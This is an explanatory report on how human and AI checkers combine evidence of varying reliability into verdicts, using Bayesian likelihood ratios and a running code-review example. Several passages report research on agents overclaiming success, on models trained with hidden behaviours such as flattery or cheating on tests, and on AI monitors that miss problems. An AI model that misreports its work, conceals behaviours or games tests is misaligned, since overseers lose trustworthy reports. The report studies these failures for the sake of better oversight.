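# How a Checker Combines Evidence of Varying Quality into a Verdict

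## What does a checker do between reading the evidence and giving a verdict?

A checker is any person, program or model that reads evidence about a claim or a piece of work and issues a verdict on it. Doctors do this when they diagnose a patient, and fact-checkers do it when they rate a politician's statement. In software, the checker is now often an AI. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs largely on their own, produce changes faster than people can read them. A common response is to have a second model review each change before it is added to the codebase, according to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). This kind of AI checker is a supervisor agent. It can gather evidence with tools, and it then accepts the work, rejects it or escalates the case, usually to a person.

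A checker reads several evidence items, such as a test result, a document, or another reviewer's opinion. Some items deserve a lot of trust and some almost none, and two items that look separate may come from the same observation. The checker combines all the items into one verdict using an aggregation rule, which may be a written formula or an overall impression that nobody spelled out.

### Four steps

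Checking involves four steps. The checker gathers evidence, reads each item to work out what it reports, and combines the items into an overall judgement of how likely the claim is to be true. It then turns that judgement into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold, the degree of certainty it requires before it will act. People tend to treat these steps as one, as does a language model that reads a stack of documents and writes "supported" in a single pass, but each step can go wrong while the other three go right.

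Gathering evidence is the easiest step to tell apart from the others. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) points out that more searching doesn't help a judge that has misread a passage it already had. If the search never found the passage, careful judging can't make up for that.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the later steps in symbols. Their simplest judge takes the work under review and whatever material somebody supplies with it, and maps the two straight to a verdict. An agentic judge goes round a loop instead. It chooses a check (open a file, run a test, search the web), receives an observation, and updates its state:

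new state = u(old state, check, observation)

When the checking stops, a different function produces the answer:

verdict = g(final state)

The function u adds each finding to the state as it arrives, and g turns the accumulated state into a verdict, even when findings contradict one another. The definition doesn't specify what u and g should be. For example, g could count favourable findings or weigh them by how trustworthy they are, and these two methods will sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same state.

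The separate steps are easy to see in VeriCUA, a working checker for AI agents that operate computers and phones through the screen (Sun, Yu and colleagues, *VeriCUA*, 2026). The checker turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, inspects screens, files and databases, and stores a finding each time an observation supports or refutes a requirement. Fixed rules then mark every requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The run counts as a success if all the mandatory requirements are met and as a failure if any is unmet. When some remain unknown and the checker has access to the live machine, it abstains, which means it judges that the evidence does not settle the question. An engineer can tighten or loosen the standard of confirmation and recompute every verdict without inspecting anything again, because the findings are stored, the rules are deterministic, and the checker gathers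 evidence separately from combining it and deciding the verdict.

The rest of this report is about how a checker combines evidence and decides on a verdict. Gathering and reading come up only where they limit what a checker can do with the evidence it has.

### What "quality" means

A checker has to keep four properties of evidence apart: reliability, relevance, completeness and independence. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, took from legal scholarship a list of three credentials for an item of evidence: relevance, credibility (here called reliability) and inferential force. Force is how strongly the item bears on the hypothesis in the end, so it depends on the other two. A checker with several items also has to ask whether they cover the whole claim and whether they are independent.

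A checker needs two figures for a source's reliability, one for how often it is right about true claims and one for how often it is right about false claims, because a single figure can mislead. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, 90 code changes ("patches") to review. At its medium effort setting, it accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches and rejected 29 of the 55 wrong ones. It was right about 69% of the patches overall, but about 94% of the correct ones and only 53% of the wrong ones. Some of the wrong patches it accepted may not be real errors, because for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

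A source's track record is also distinct from the quality of the evidence it now provides. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) varies the two separately in tests of language models. Source history is how often a source's earlier reports matched later verification, while a particular photograph or log may be poor because part of the identifier is missing. For example, a witness who has never been wrong may have seen only half of a licence plate. NATO's system for intelligence reports also grades the two separately, with one character for the source and another for the information.

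An item of evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim at issue. Suppose an agent's task is to edit a document and save it. A screenshot of the new text is good evidence that the text is on the screen, but it doesn't establish that the file on disk has changed. The checker has to look at the file to know that. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites so that some returned an apparently successful response while the server stored nothing. Six browser agents failed 70% of their runs under that family of alterations.

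Completeness is a property of a set of items, not of any single item. Pavlíček and colleagues use the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Each passage can be accurate, relevant and from an excellent source, but any two of them are not enough to settle the claim. A search is likely to miss the passage about Alder, because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France".

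Items are independent when they do not share a source of error. Juchli (2013), in *The evidential foundations of probabilistic reasoning*, a review of Schum's book on the subject, gives the example of two laboratories analysing one DNA trace. The second result does not make the evidence twice as strong. It guards against a mistake by the first laboratory, but not against the possibility that the trace reached the scene innocently, which affects both results. Zhang and colleagues call the extreme case a relay, meaning a messenger who passes on a record faithfully without adding an observation, so ten relays of one record still count as one record. Shared errors can be harder to spot in software. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a newly written test can rest on the same misreading of the bug report that produced the faulty patch, in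 which case the test will pass for the wrong reason.

To judge any of this, a checker needs what Schum calls ancillary evidence, which is evidence about other evidence. It includes provenance, the record of where an item came from. Ancillary evidence can make up much of a case. Schum and Jay Kadane analysed 395 items from the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921. They classed 164 items as bearing directly on what the prosecution had to prove and the other 231 as bearing on the strength of the rest.

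### Probability terms

The theory of combining evidence uses a few terms, and a medical example can introduce most of them. In *Likelihood ratios*, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) consider a patient over 40 in southern India who may have glaucoma, an eye disease.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. The base rate is the probability before anyone has looked at evidence about the particular case. Here it is 0.025, because about 2.5% of that population has the most common form of the disease. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, which here is 0.025 / 0.975, or about 1 to 39. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, about −3.7 for this patient (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 means even odds and log-odds of 0, while 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. The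 logarithm is useful because it turns the multiplication of odds into addition.

Now the doctor orders a scan of the nerve fibres. It comes back positive for 60% of people with glaucoma and 3% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the first figure divided by the second, 0.60 / 0.03 = 20, so a positive result is 20 times as likely if the patient has glaucoma as if not. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no information, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* defines the ratio for a negative result as the false negative rate divided by the true negative rate, which for this scan is 0.40 / 0.97, or about 0.41.

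A ratio of twenty is large, but the positive scan raises the patient's probability from 2.5% to only about 34% because the base rate is so low. (Parikh and colleagues round the odds along the way and get 38%.) The base rate also matters in code review. Shen and colleagues estimate that if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 90.9% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort are correct. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, the figure falls to 66.6%, even though the reviewer is just as good.

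Whether 34% is enough depends on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a doctor may want to be more than 90% sure before starting treatment, though the right level varies with the disease, the examiner and the patient. Similarly, a supervisor agent might set its threshold at 95% for a change to a payment system and 70% for a throwaway prototype. The same evidence could then correctly lead to different verdicts in the two cases.

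Here, a false positive is sound work that the checker wrongly flags, and a false negative is faulty work that it lets through. Opus at medium effort had a false positive rate of 6% (2 of 35) and a false negative rate of 47% (26 of 55). Papers define these terms differently, which causes confusion. Sun and colleagues, for instance, call it a false positive when the checker accepts a failed run.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a checker assigns 0.80 to a hundred claims, about eighty of them should turn out true. This is a good property, but a well-calibrated checker can still provide little information. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran a computer-using agent on 361 tasks. The agent claimed success at the end of 331 runs and had succeeded in 267 of them. A supervisor that assigned 0.81 to every such claim would have been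 well calibrated across the set, but its scores would have added almost nothing to the agent's overall success rate of 80%.

### The running example

A coding agent, the worker, says that it has fixed a bug. A supervisor agent has to decide whether to accept the patch, and it holds three evidence items. The tests pass, a reviewer flags a defect, and the worker reports success. Past experience tells the supervisor how often it would see each item in either case:

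| Evidence item | Probability if the bug is fixed | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A reviewer flags a defect | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The worker reports success | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The prior odds are even: before reading anything, the supervisor thinks it as likely as not that the bug is fixed. Assume also, for the moment, that the items are independent once the true state of the bug is given. (That's generous. A worker may well report success because it saw the tests pass.)

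The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. Tests sample only part of what a program does, so a faulty patch can pass them all. *SWE-Proof* (2026) took patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software issues, and had an adversarial auditor write further tests to distinguish them from the reference fix. The new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. Faulty patches that pass the original tests often have serious errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) inspected 100 of them by hand and found that 47% had faulty logic and 35% were incomplete fixes. The 26.8% does not directly support the 0.30 in the table, because it is the share of passing patches that are wrong, while 0.30 is the share of wrong patches that pass. Converting one to the other requires a base rate, and confusing them is known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy.

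The reviewer in the table objects to sound work more often than Opus does (0.20 against 0.06) and catches somewhat more of the faulty work (0.60 against 0.53). Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same study, withheld approval from 7 of the 35 correct patches at medium effort, the same rate as the table's reviewer.

A worker may report success whether or not it succeeded. Kumar and colleagues' agent claimed success almost as often in its failed runs (64 of 71, or 0.90) as in its successful ones (267 of 290, or 0.92). In a harder test on altered websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that Yin and colleagues' six agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Reports can also misdescribe the work itself. In the review tasks covered by *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs,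 and in most of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Under VeriCUA's rules, the checker may use a completion message to decide where to look next, but cannot mark a requirement as met on the basis of that message alone.

Two of the three items favour accepting the patch and one favours rejecting it, so a supervisor that took a vote would accept it. But the items are far from equal, and one of the two favourable ones is a report that this worker makes nine times out of ten even when the bug is still there. The supervisor has to work out how confident it should be in the fix, given the reviewer's objection, and whether that is enough to accept the patch.

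## How often does accurate evidence still end in a wrong verdict?

The supervisor could understand all three items about the patch and still get the verdict wrong. It's hard to tell from accuracy scores how often checkers do this, because the scores count an error the same way whether the checker never found the evidence or misused it. To separate the two, researchers have to record what evidence reached the checker and then go through its errors, as several groups did in 2026. The share of errors that checkers made with the deciding evidence in view ranged from about a fifth to, in one test, all of them. Much of that variation comes from how hard the evidence was to find.

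### When the evidence is easy to find

Pavlíček and colleagues followed the evidence most closely, using 293 claims from three public collections. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims to check against Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC contains real claims from fact-checking websites. Annotators had labelled each claim (supported, refuted, not enough information or, in AVeriTeC, conflicting evidence) and recorded the passages they based the label on. For each claim, a search step chose up to eight passages, and Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, gave a verdict based on them.

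In the first half of the experiment, the search covered only material that the annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a few questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search would succeed here, and the judge received all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Sixteen of those were Wikipedia claims for which the annotators had found no evidence. The other 62 had annotated evidence, and the judge had received all of it for 56 of them.

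The most common error was to abstain when the evidence was enough to settle the claim. The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the judge had the complete evidence. An overcautious judge could explain fewer than half of these 33 errors, because the judge abstained in only 15 of them. In the other 18, it returned a different verdict, which the system's own validation rules overturned.

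A program checks the judge's reply against these rules. The reply contains a verdict, a written justification, and a note on whether each passage supports or refutes the claim. Under one rule, the program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If the reply fails a rule, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

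One FEVER claim states that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that it does. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its justification, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Five of the 18 overturned verdicts followed this pattern. The program would have got all five right if it had ignored the verdict field and worked out the verdict from the judge's notes on the passages.

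Another eight of the 18 came from a rule for claims about who said what. When a claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its date. This crude trigger also fired on a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because somebody had "declared" the case, and on "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" was treated as a verb. Across all 293 claims, the rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right.

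On AVeriTeC, validation reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66, although it would have failed on every other kind of claim. On the Wikipedia claims, the rules did about as much good as harm. Pavlíček and colleagues argue that safeguards make errors too, and that designers should measure how often. They don't recommend dropping validation, since a verdict that readers can't trace to a passage is of little use to them.

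In most of its own 15 abstentions, the judge seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For example, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge, arguably correctly, did not conclude from this that the film isn't horror. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators took that as a refutation, while the judge answered that the passages did not address the event itself. Four more cases needed a small further step, such as dividing one count by another to check a percentage. These finer categories are tentative, because an AI model proposed them and nobody validated them independently.

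A larger model would not necessarily have done better. The researchers gave identical sets of passages to ten judges from eight model families, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. Every judge abstained on some claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. These abstentions ranged from 17 to 82 out of 215, and the smallest model had the fewest. Across the ten judges, the validation rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22. The Labor Day contradiction was not limited to one small model. In 27 replies, from eight of the ten judges, the verdict field contradicted every passage that the judge had assessed with confidence. Nobody checked whether these sets of passages were complete, so the comparison doesn't show how often the ten judges failed with full evidence.

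### When the checker has to find the evidence

In the second half of the experiment, the same model checked the same claims against full collections: 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The errors on claims with annotated evidence now had a different distribution:

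| What had happened to the annotated evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but a later step dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| It all reached the judge, and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| A technical failure occurred | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With full collections, 68 of the 90 errors had some evidence missing and only 20 had all of it. But the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because for AVeriTeC the first counts the annotators' answers and the second counts the web pages they cited. A judge may be able to do without a cited page, and the system still reached the right verdict on 23 of the 60 claims that had one missing from the collection.

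The Wikipedia claims fit the explanation less well. The system made 27 errors on claims with annotated evidence in both conditions, but it did much worse on the 65 claims that the annotators had marked as lacking evidence. It handled 49 of these correctly with the small stores, many of which held nothing on the subject, and only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where the search always found something related. Nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of these verdicts may be justified by passages that the annotators overlooked, but nobody checked. If they are not, the judge became too confident when evidence was merely on topic, even though it had been too cautious when evidence was sufficient.

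Extra searching did not solve the problem. An agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the simple system. It delivered complete evidence to the judge for fewer claims than the simple system did. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, the agent's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

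The strongest case that poor retrieval causes wrong verdicts comes from experiments that replace retrieved evidence with "gold" evidence, the passages human annotators chose. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, did this for two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on four collections of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and collection. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

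Poor evidence lowers accuracy substantially, but even with the right evidence, somewhere between a seventh and a half of the larger Llama model's verdicts would still disagree with the label, depending on the dataset. With ordinary retrieved evidence, the model scored about 71% on AVeriTeC, 47% on SciFact (claims about biomedical research), 35% on ClimateCheck (social media posts about the climate) and 44% on ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia). Adding the gains from gold evidence gives roughly 85%, 65%, 50% and 66%. These sums are approximate because the two measurements used slightly different search methods.

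Some of those labels may be wrong. Usmanova and colleagues had two AI annotators review 40 sampled errors, and both classed 38% of them as labelling mistakes or as debatable. Every study of this kind has this problem, because it counts a disagreement with somebody's label as an error.

Retrieved evidence sometimes made verdicts less accurate. On ClimateCheck, the two Llama models were 24 and 19 points less accurate with it than with the claim alone. The posts are informal and the evidence consists of scientific abstracts, so the search often returns papers that have little to do with the post. A judge that recognised these papers as irrelevant could have ignored them without losing accuracy. The search and the judge therefore both contributed to the drop, and replacing the evidence can't show how much each contributed.

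Search failures also cause most wrong verdicts on long video. *PlaylistEval* (2026) examined 100 cases that the four strongest video judges got wrong. In about 61, the search never found the deciding evidence. In about 15, it found the right half-minute of footage, but none of the sampled frames showed the deciding moment. The judge had the evidence in about 22, the same share of errors as in the fact-checking experiment with full collections. In about 6 of those, it misread the frame (handwriting, for example), and in about 16 it drew the wrong conclusion because other retrieved clips misled it. The researchers attributed the other 2 or so to faulty labels.

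*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that accepted a wrong answer about the flag of Chad from memory and corrected itself after a web search. In other cases, the judge's verdict was still wrong after the search, even though the retrieved text contained the relevant evidence.

### When the checker already has the agent's work

A supervisor agent is often closer to the first condition than the second, because it already has the patch, the test log and the worker's transcript and doesn't have to search the web for them. The difficulty is that they may be very long.

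Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges in this position. The judges decide whether a piece of work meets each requirement in a list, called a rubric. The test has 2,458 items, each pairing an agent's output with one requirement and a human label. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and coding transcripts averaging about 49,000. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that a judge could not settle from the material supplied.

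Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7) and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding transcripts (89.4). Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing scores 50. Human annotators averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the transcripts when compared with the final labels. The best models were therefore about as accurate as a trained person, but they still made errors on material that contained the answer.

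Peng and colleagues read the leading models' incorrect judgements and found two main kinds. In partial satisfaction, the judge lets faulty work through because it treats evidence that part of a requirement is met as if it covered the whole. In requirement expansion, the judge adds conditions that the requirement doesn't contain, such as particular wording or an unrequested explanation, and so flags sound work.

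In one example, a judge is right about what happened but wrong about whether it met the requirement. A user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refused, explaining that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. That rule was part of its hidden instructions, and the requirement was that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase them. The judge passed the assistant because it had refused to reveal secrets, even though it had paraphrased the hidden rule.

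A model that is strict in one setting can be lenient in another. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required in coding transcripts, yet it often accepted partial reasoning in research reports. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 also failed on mostly different items, with an average overlap in errors of only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. If the evidence were causing most of the errors, the three models should have failed on more of the same items.

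Accuracy also depended on how many questions the judge answered at once. Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about the same coding transcript into a single call, and every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. The transcript hadn't changed, so missing evidence can't explain the drop.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to trace a monitor's failures. Its monitors look for decisions in an agent's work that a user would want to check. In the first of three tests, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to notice that the code settled matters the document left open. In the second, they changed what the code did without causing any existing test to fail, for instance by replacing an exact-match score with one based on similar meaning. The third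 used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something, and the monitor saw only what came before the objection.

For three monitors (GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), the researchers assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Either the monitor never opened a file it needed, the system opened the file but didn't show the monitor the relevant part, or the monitor had the evidence and misjudged it. Misjudgement accounted for 74–81% of the failures on deleted requirements, depending on the monitor, 69–77% of the failures to locate the change in altered code, and all of the failures in the real sessions. The shares were similar when a second AI model scored the same answers. Each monitor missed more than half of the 484 deleted requirements and between 55 and 59 of the 100 decisions in the real sessions.

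"Misjudgement" here is the default label for any wrong verdict when the evidence was visible to the monitor. In the real sessions the monitor received the whole history, so every wrong verdict counted as misjudgement. But those histories average 54,000 tokens, and a passage can be in the input without affecting the verdict. When monitors read the original sessions directly, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Some of what Sun, Yan and colleagues count as misjudgement is therefore probably a failure to find the relevant lines in a long text.

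### When more evidence makes an investigator worse

A checker that gathers evidence as it goes has another problem, because what it reads first affects what it looks for next. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. For example, one model flatters the user, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 has to identify the behaviour. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. It submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers made 16 runs per model in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

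With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when a tool gave it summaries of 50 earlier conversations between the target and Petri, a separate auditing program. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. This tool has a helper model write varied text openings, asks the target to continue each one outside the usual chat format, and returns all the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

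A tool can uncover good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three causes.

First, agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Another tool let the agent dictate the opening words of the target's reply, which can push a model into saying something it would normally avoid. But the agent often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

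Accurate evidence can also lead to a wrong verdict by distracting the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to users even when they are wrong, which agents identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But agents identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. These targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the evidence itself was inaccurate.

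The third cause is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. A tool that inspects the target's internal activity found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents interpreted it as flattery.

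Only this last cause is clearly a failure to use evidence the agent already had. Underusing a tool is a failure to gather evidence. Distraction is partly that too, because Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and did not cover all 14 behaviours. Even an accurate summary is weak evidence if the conversations don't bear on the behaviour being investigated. The experiment also used a small model as the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The best tool also helped unevenly. On the hardest group of targets, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two points.

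### Five kinds of failure

The cases in which a checker had the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict can be sorted into five kinds. The patch from the running example could fall victim to any of them:

| Failure | How it could happen with the patch |
|---|---|
| Misread item | The reviewer's objection concerns a different function, and the supervisor takes it to be about the fix. |
| Wrong weight | The supervisor treats the worker's report of success as if it were as informative as the tests. |
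| Wrong rule | The supervisor takes a majority vote of the three items. |
| Verdict inconsistent with the checker's own reasoning | The supervisor's written analysis concludes that the bug remains, and it then returns "accept". |
| Verdict altered by a safeguard | The supervisor rightly accepts the patch, but a filter rejects any patch whose review contains the word "defect". |

Where researchers have separated misreading from misjudgement, misreading seems to be the smaller problem, as in the video cases (6 misreadings and 16 misjudgements). Incorrect weighting is harder to observe because a checker rarely states how much each item counted. The harm from irrelevant abstracts in ClimateCheck and the influence of the Petri summaries are likely examples. Testing whether language models give more weight to reliable sources requires a different kind of experiment, one that varies the source's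 reliability and keeps the content fixed.

A checker can read and weigh every item well and still reach a wrong verdict by applying a wrong rule. In partial satisfaction, the judge applies the rule "some of it is enough" to a requirement that demands all of it. Requirement expansion also applies a wrong rule, as does refusing to treat a satirical source as a refutation, if the annotators were right.

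*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. Their instructions explained that answer in detail, with three examples. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges read both parts and returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Across 150 claims that annotators had labelled conflicting, the panel chose one side in 18.7%. Four newer judges working alone did so in between 21.3% and 48.0%. Nobody has independently confirmed the labels, so the true rates could differ.

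The same experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a checker applied a wrong rule or gave a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning. Xu took the claims on which a judge had wrongly picked a side and asked the same judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges with valid results on this test recognised the conflict in about two thirds of their own errors, and reported one on less than 12% of the claims where they had been right to pick a side. They could evidently recognise the conflict when asked, but it did not change their verdict.

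The right repair depends on the type of failure. More evidence won't help a judge that writes "supported" after reasoning its way to "refuted", but a program that derives the verdict from the judge's findings might. A faulty safeguard needs a better trigger or a narrower scope. An engineer can look for signs of both problems without knowing the right answer, by comparing the verdict with the recorded findings and by saving the verdict before and after each safeguard runs. To detect wrong weights or rules, however, someone has to work out what verdict the same evidence should have produced.

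## What is the correct way to combine evidence of known quality?

When a checker knows how reliable each of its sources is, as the supervisor in the running example does, probability theory determines how confident it should be after reading them. The calculation takes a few lines, and an engineer can judge a checker's weights and rules against the result.

### Adding up the evidence

Call the claim H and an evidence item E. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the claim once the checker has read the item:

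P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of seeing this item if the claim is true. The theorem also gives the probability that the claim is false:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves a statement about odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

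The posterior odds are the odds after the checker has read the item, and the fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio (LR). With several items, the checker multiplies by one ratio after another, which in log-odds becomes a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log LR1 + log LR2 + log LR3 + ...

This sum is correct if the items are independent given the truth. For the patch, this means the reviewer objects to sound fixes equally often whether they pass or fail the tests, and likewise for faulty fixes. Test results and objections will still be correlated across all patches, because both depend on whether the bug is fixed. If the items share some other cause, the checker has to calculate the second item's ratio from its probability given both the truth and the first item. An item that only repeats an earlier one then has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

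*Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Turing was already using the ratio in 1941 without mentioning Bayes. When Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing replied, "I suppose so". Turing measured the weight in bans, which use base-10 logarithms, and in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Evidence that doubles the odds weighs about 3 decibans, and evidence that multiplies them by ten weighs 10. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight that human judgement could perceive.

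Good also argued that no other measure would work. He held that the weight of an item should depend only on how probable the item is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, and that the final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. These requirements lead to the likelihood ratio, or to its logarithm if the weights must also add up. The change in probability does not meet them. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are equal changes, but the first triples the odds and the second makes the claim certain.

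Because the rule is a sum, the order in which the checker reads the items doesn't matter. Turing showed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, so a checker that weighs everything correctly can expect even a weak item to help, or at worst to make no difference. An ideal investigator in the AuditBench experiment would have given the distracting summaries their proper weight, even if it was close to zero, and carried on asking questions.

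### The patch

The table of probabilities for the running example gives these ratios, with natural logarithms:

| Evidence item | Likelihood ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.17 | +1.15 |
| A reviewer flags a defect | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 | −1.10 |
| The worker reports success | 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.10 | +0.10 |
| All three | 1.16 | +0.15 |

The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are 1.16 to 1 and the probability that the bug is fixed is about 0.54. The reviewer's objection almost cancels the passing tests, and the worker's report adds very little. Together the three items weigh about two thirds of a deciban, which is less than Good thought a person could notice. The majority vote therefore accepts a patch that is only slightly more likely to be sound than not.

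Other patches can win the same vote with a much lower probability. To calculate that probability, the supervisor needs the ratios for the opposite findings. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 if the reviewer raises no objection, 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.07 if the tests fail, and 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 if the worker admits failure.

| Tests | Reviewer | Worker | Vote | Probability that the bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
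| Pass | Objects | Reports success | 2–1 to accept | 0.54 |
| Pass | No objection | Reports failure | 2–1 to accept | 0.39 |
| Fail | No objection | Reports success | 2–1 to accept | 0.14 |

A source's two findings can differ greatly in weight. This worker's claim of success barely changes the odds, but an admission of failure divides them by ten. A failed test also moves the odds much further than a passed one. Voting doesn't account for these differences, and neither does any scheme that gives each source a fixed number of points.

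### From a probability to a verdict

The even prior odds were an assumption. If 10% of this worker's patches fix their bugs, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same evidence brings the probability to 0.11. If 90% do, the probability becomes 0.91. The evidence adds just 0.15 to the log-odds in each case, so the result depends mostly on the base rate.

The verdict also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that accepting a faulty patch costs c times as much as rejecting a sound one. If p is the probability that the patch is sound, accepting it has an expected cost of c × (1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected cost of p. Accepting is cheaper when

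p / (1 − p) > c

With equal costs, the supervisor should accept anything above 0.5. The earlier threshold of 0.70 for a throwaway prototype means that a false acceptance costs about 2.3 times as much as a false rejection, and the threshold of 0.95 for a payment system means that it costs 19 times as much. With the three items from the running example, the verdicts are as follows:

| Share of patches that are sound | Probability after the evidence | Equal costs | Prototype (0.70) | Payment system (0.95) |
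|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 50% | 0.54 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 90% | 0.91 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

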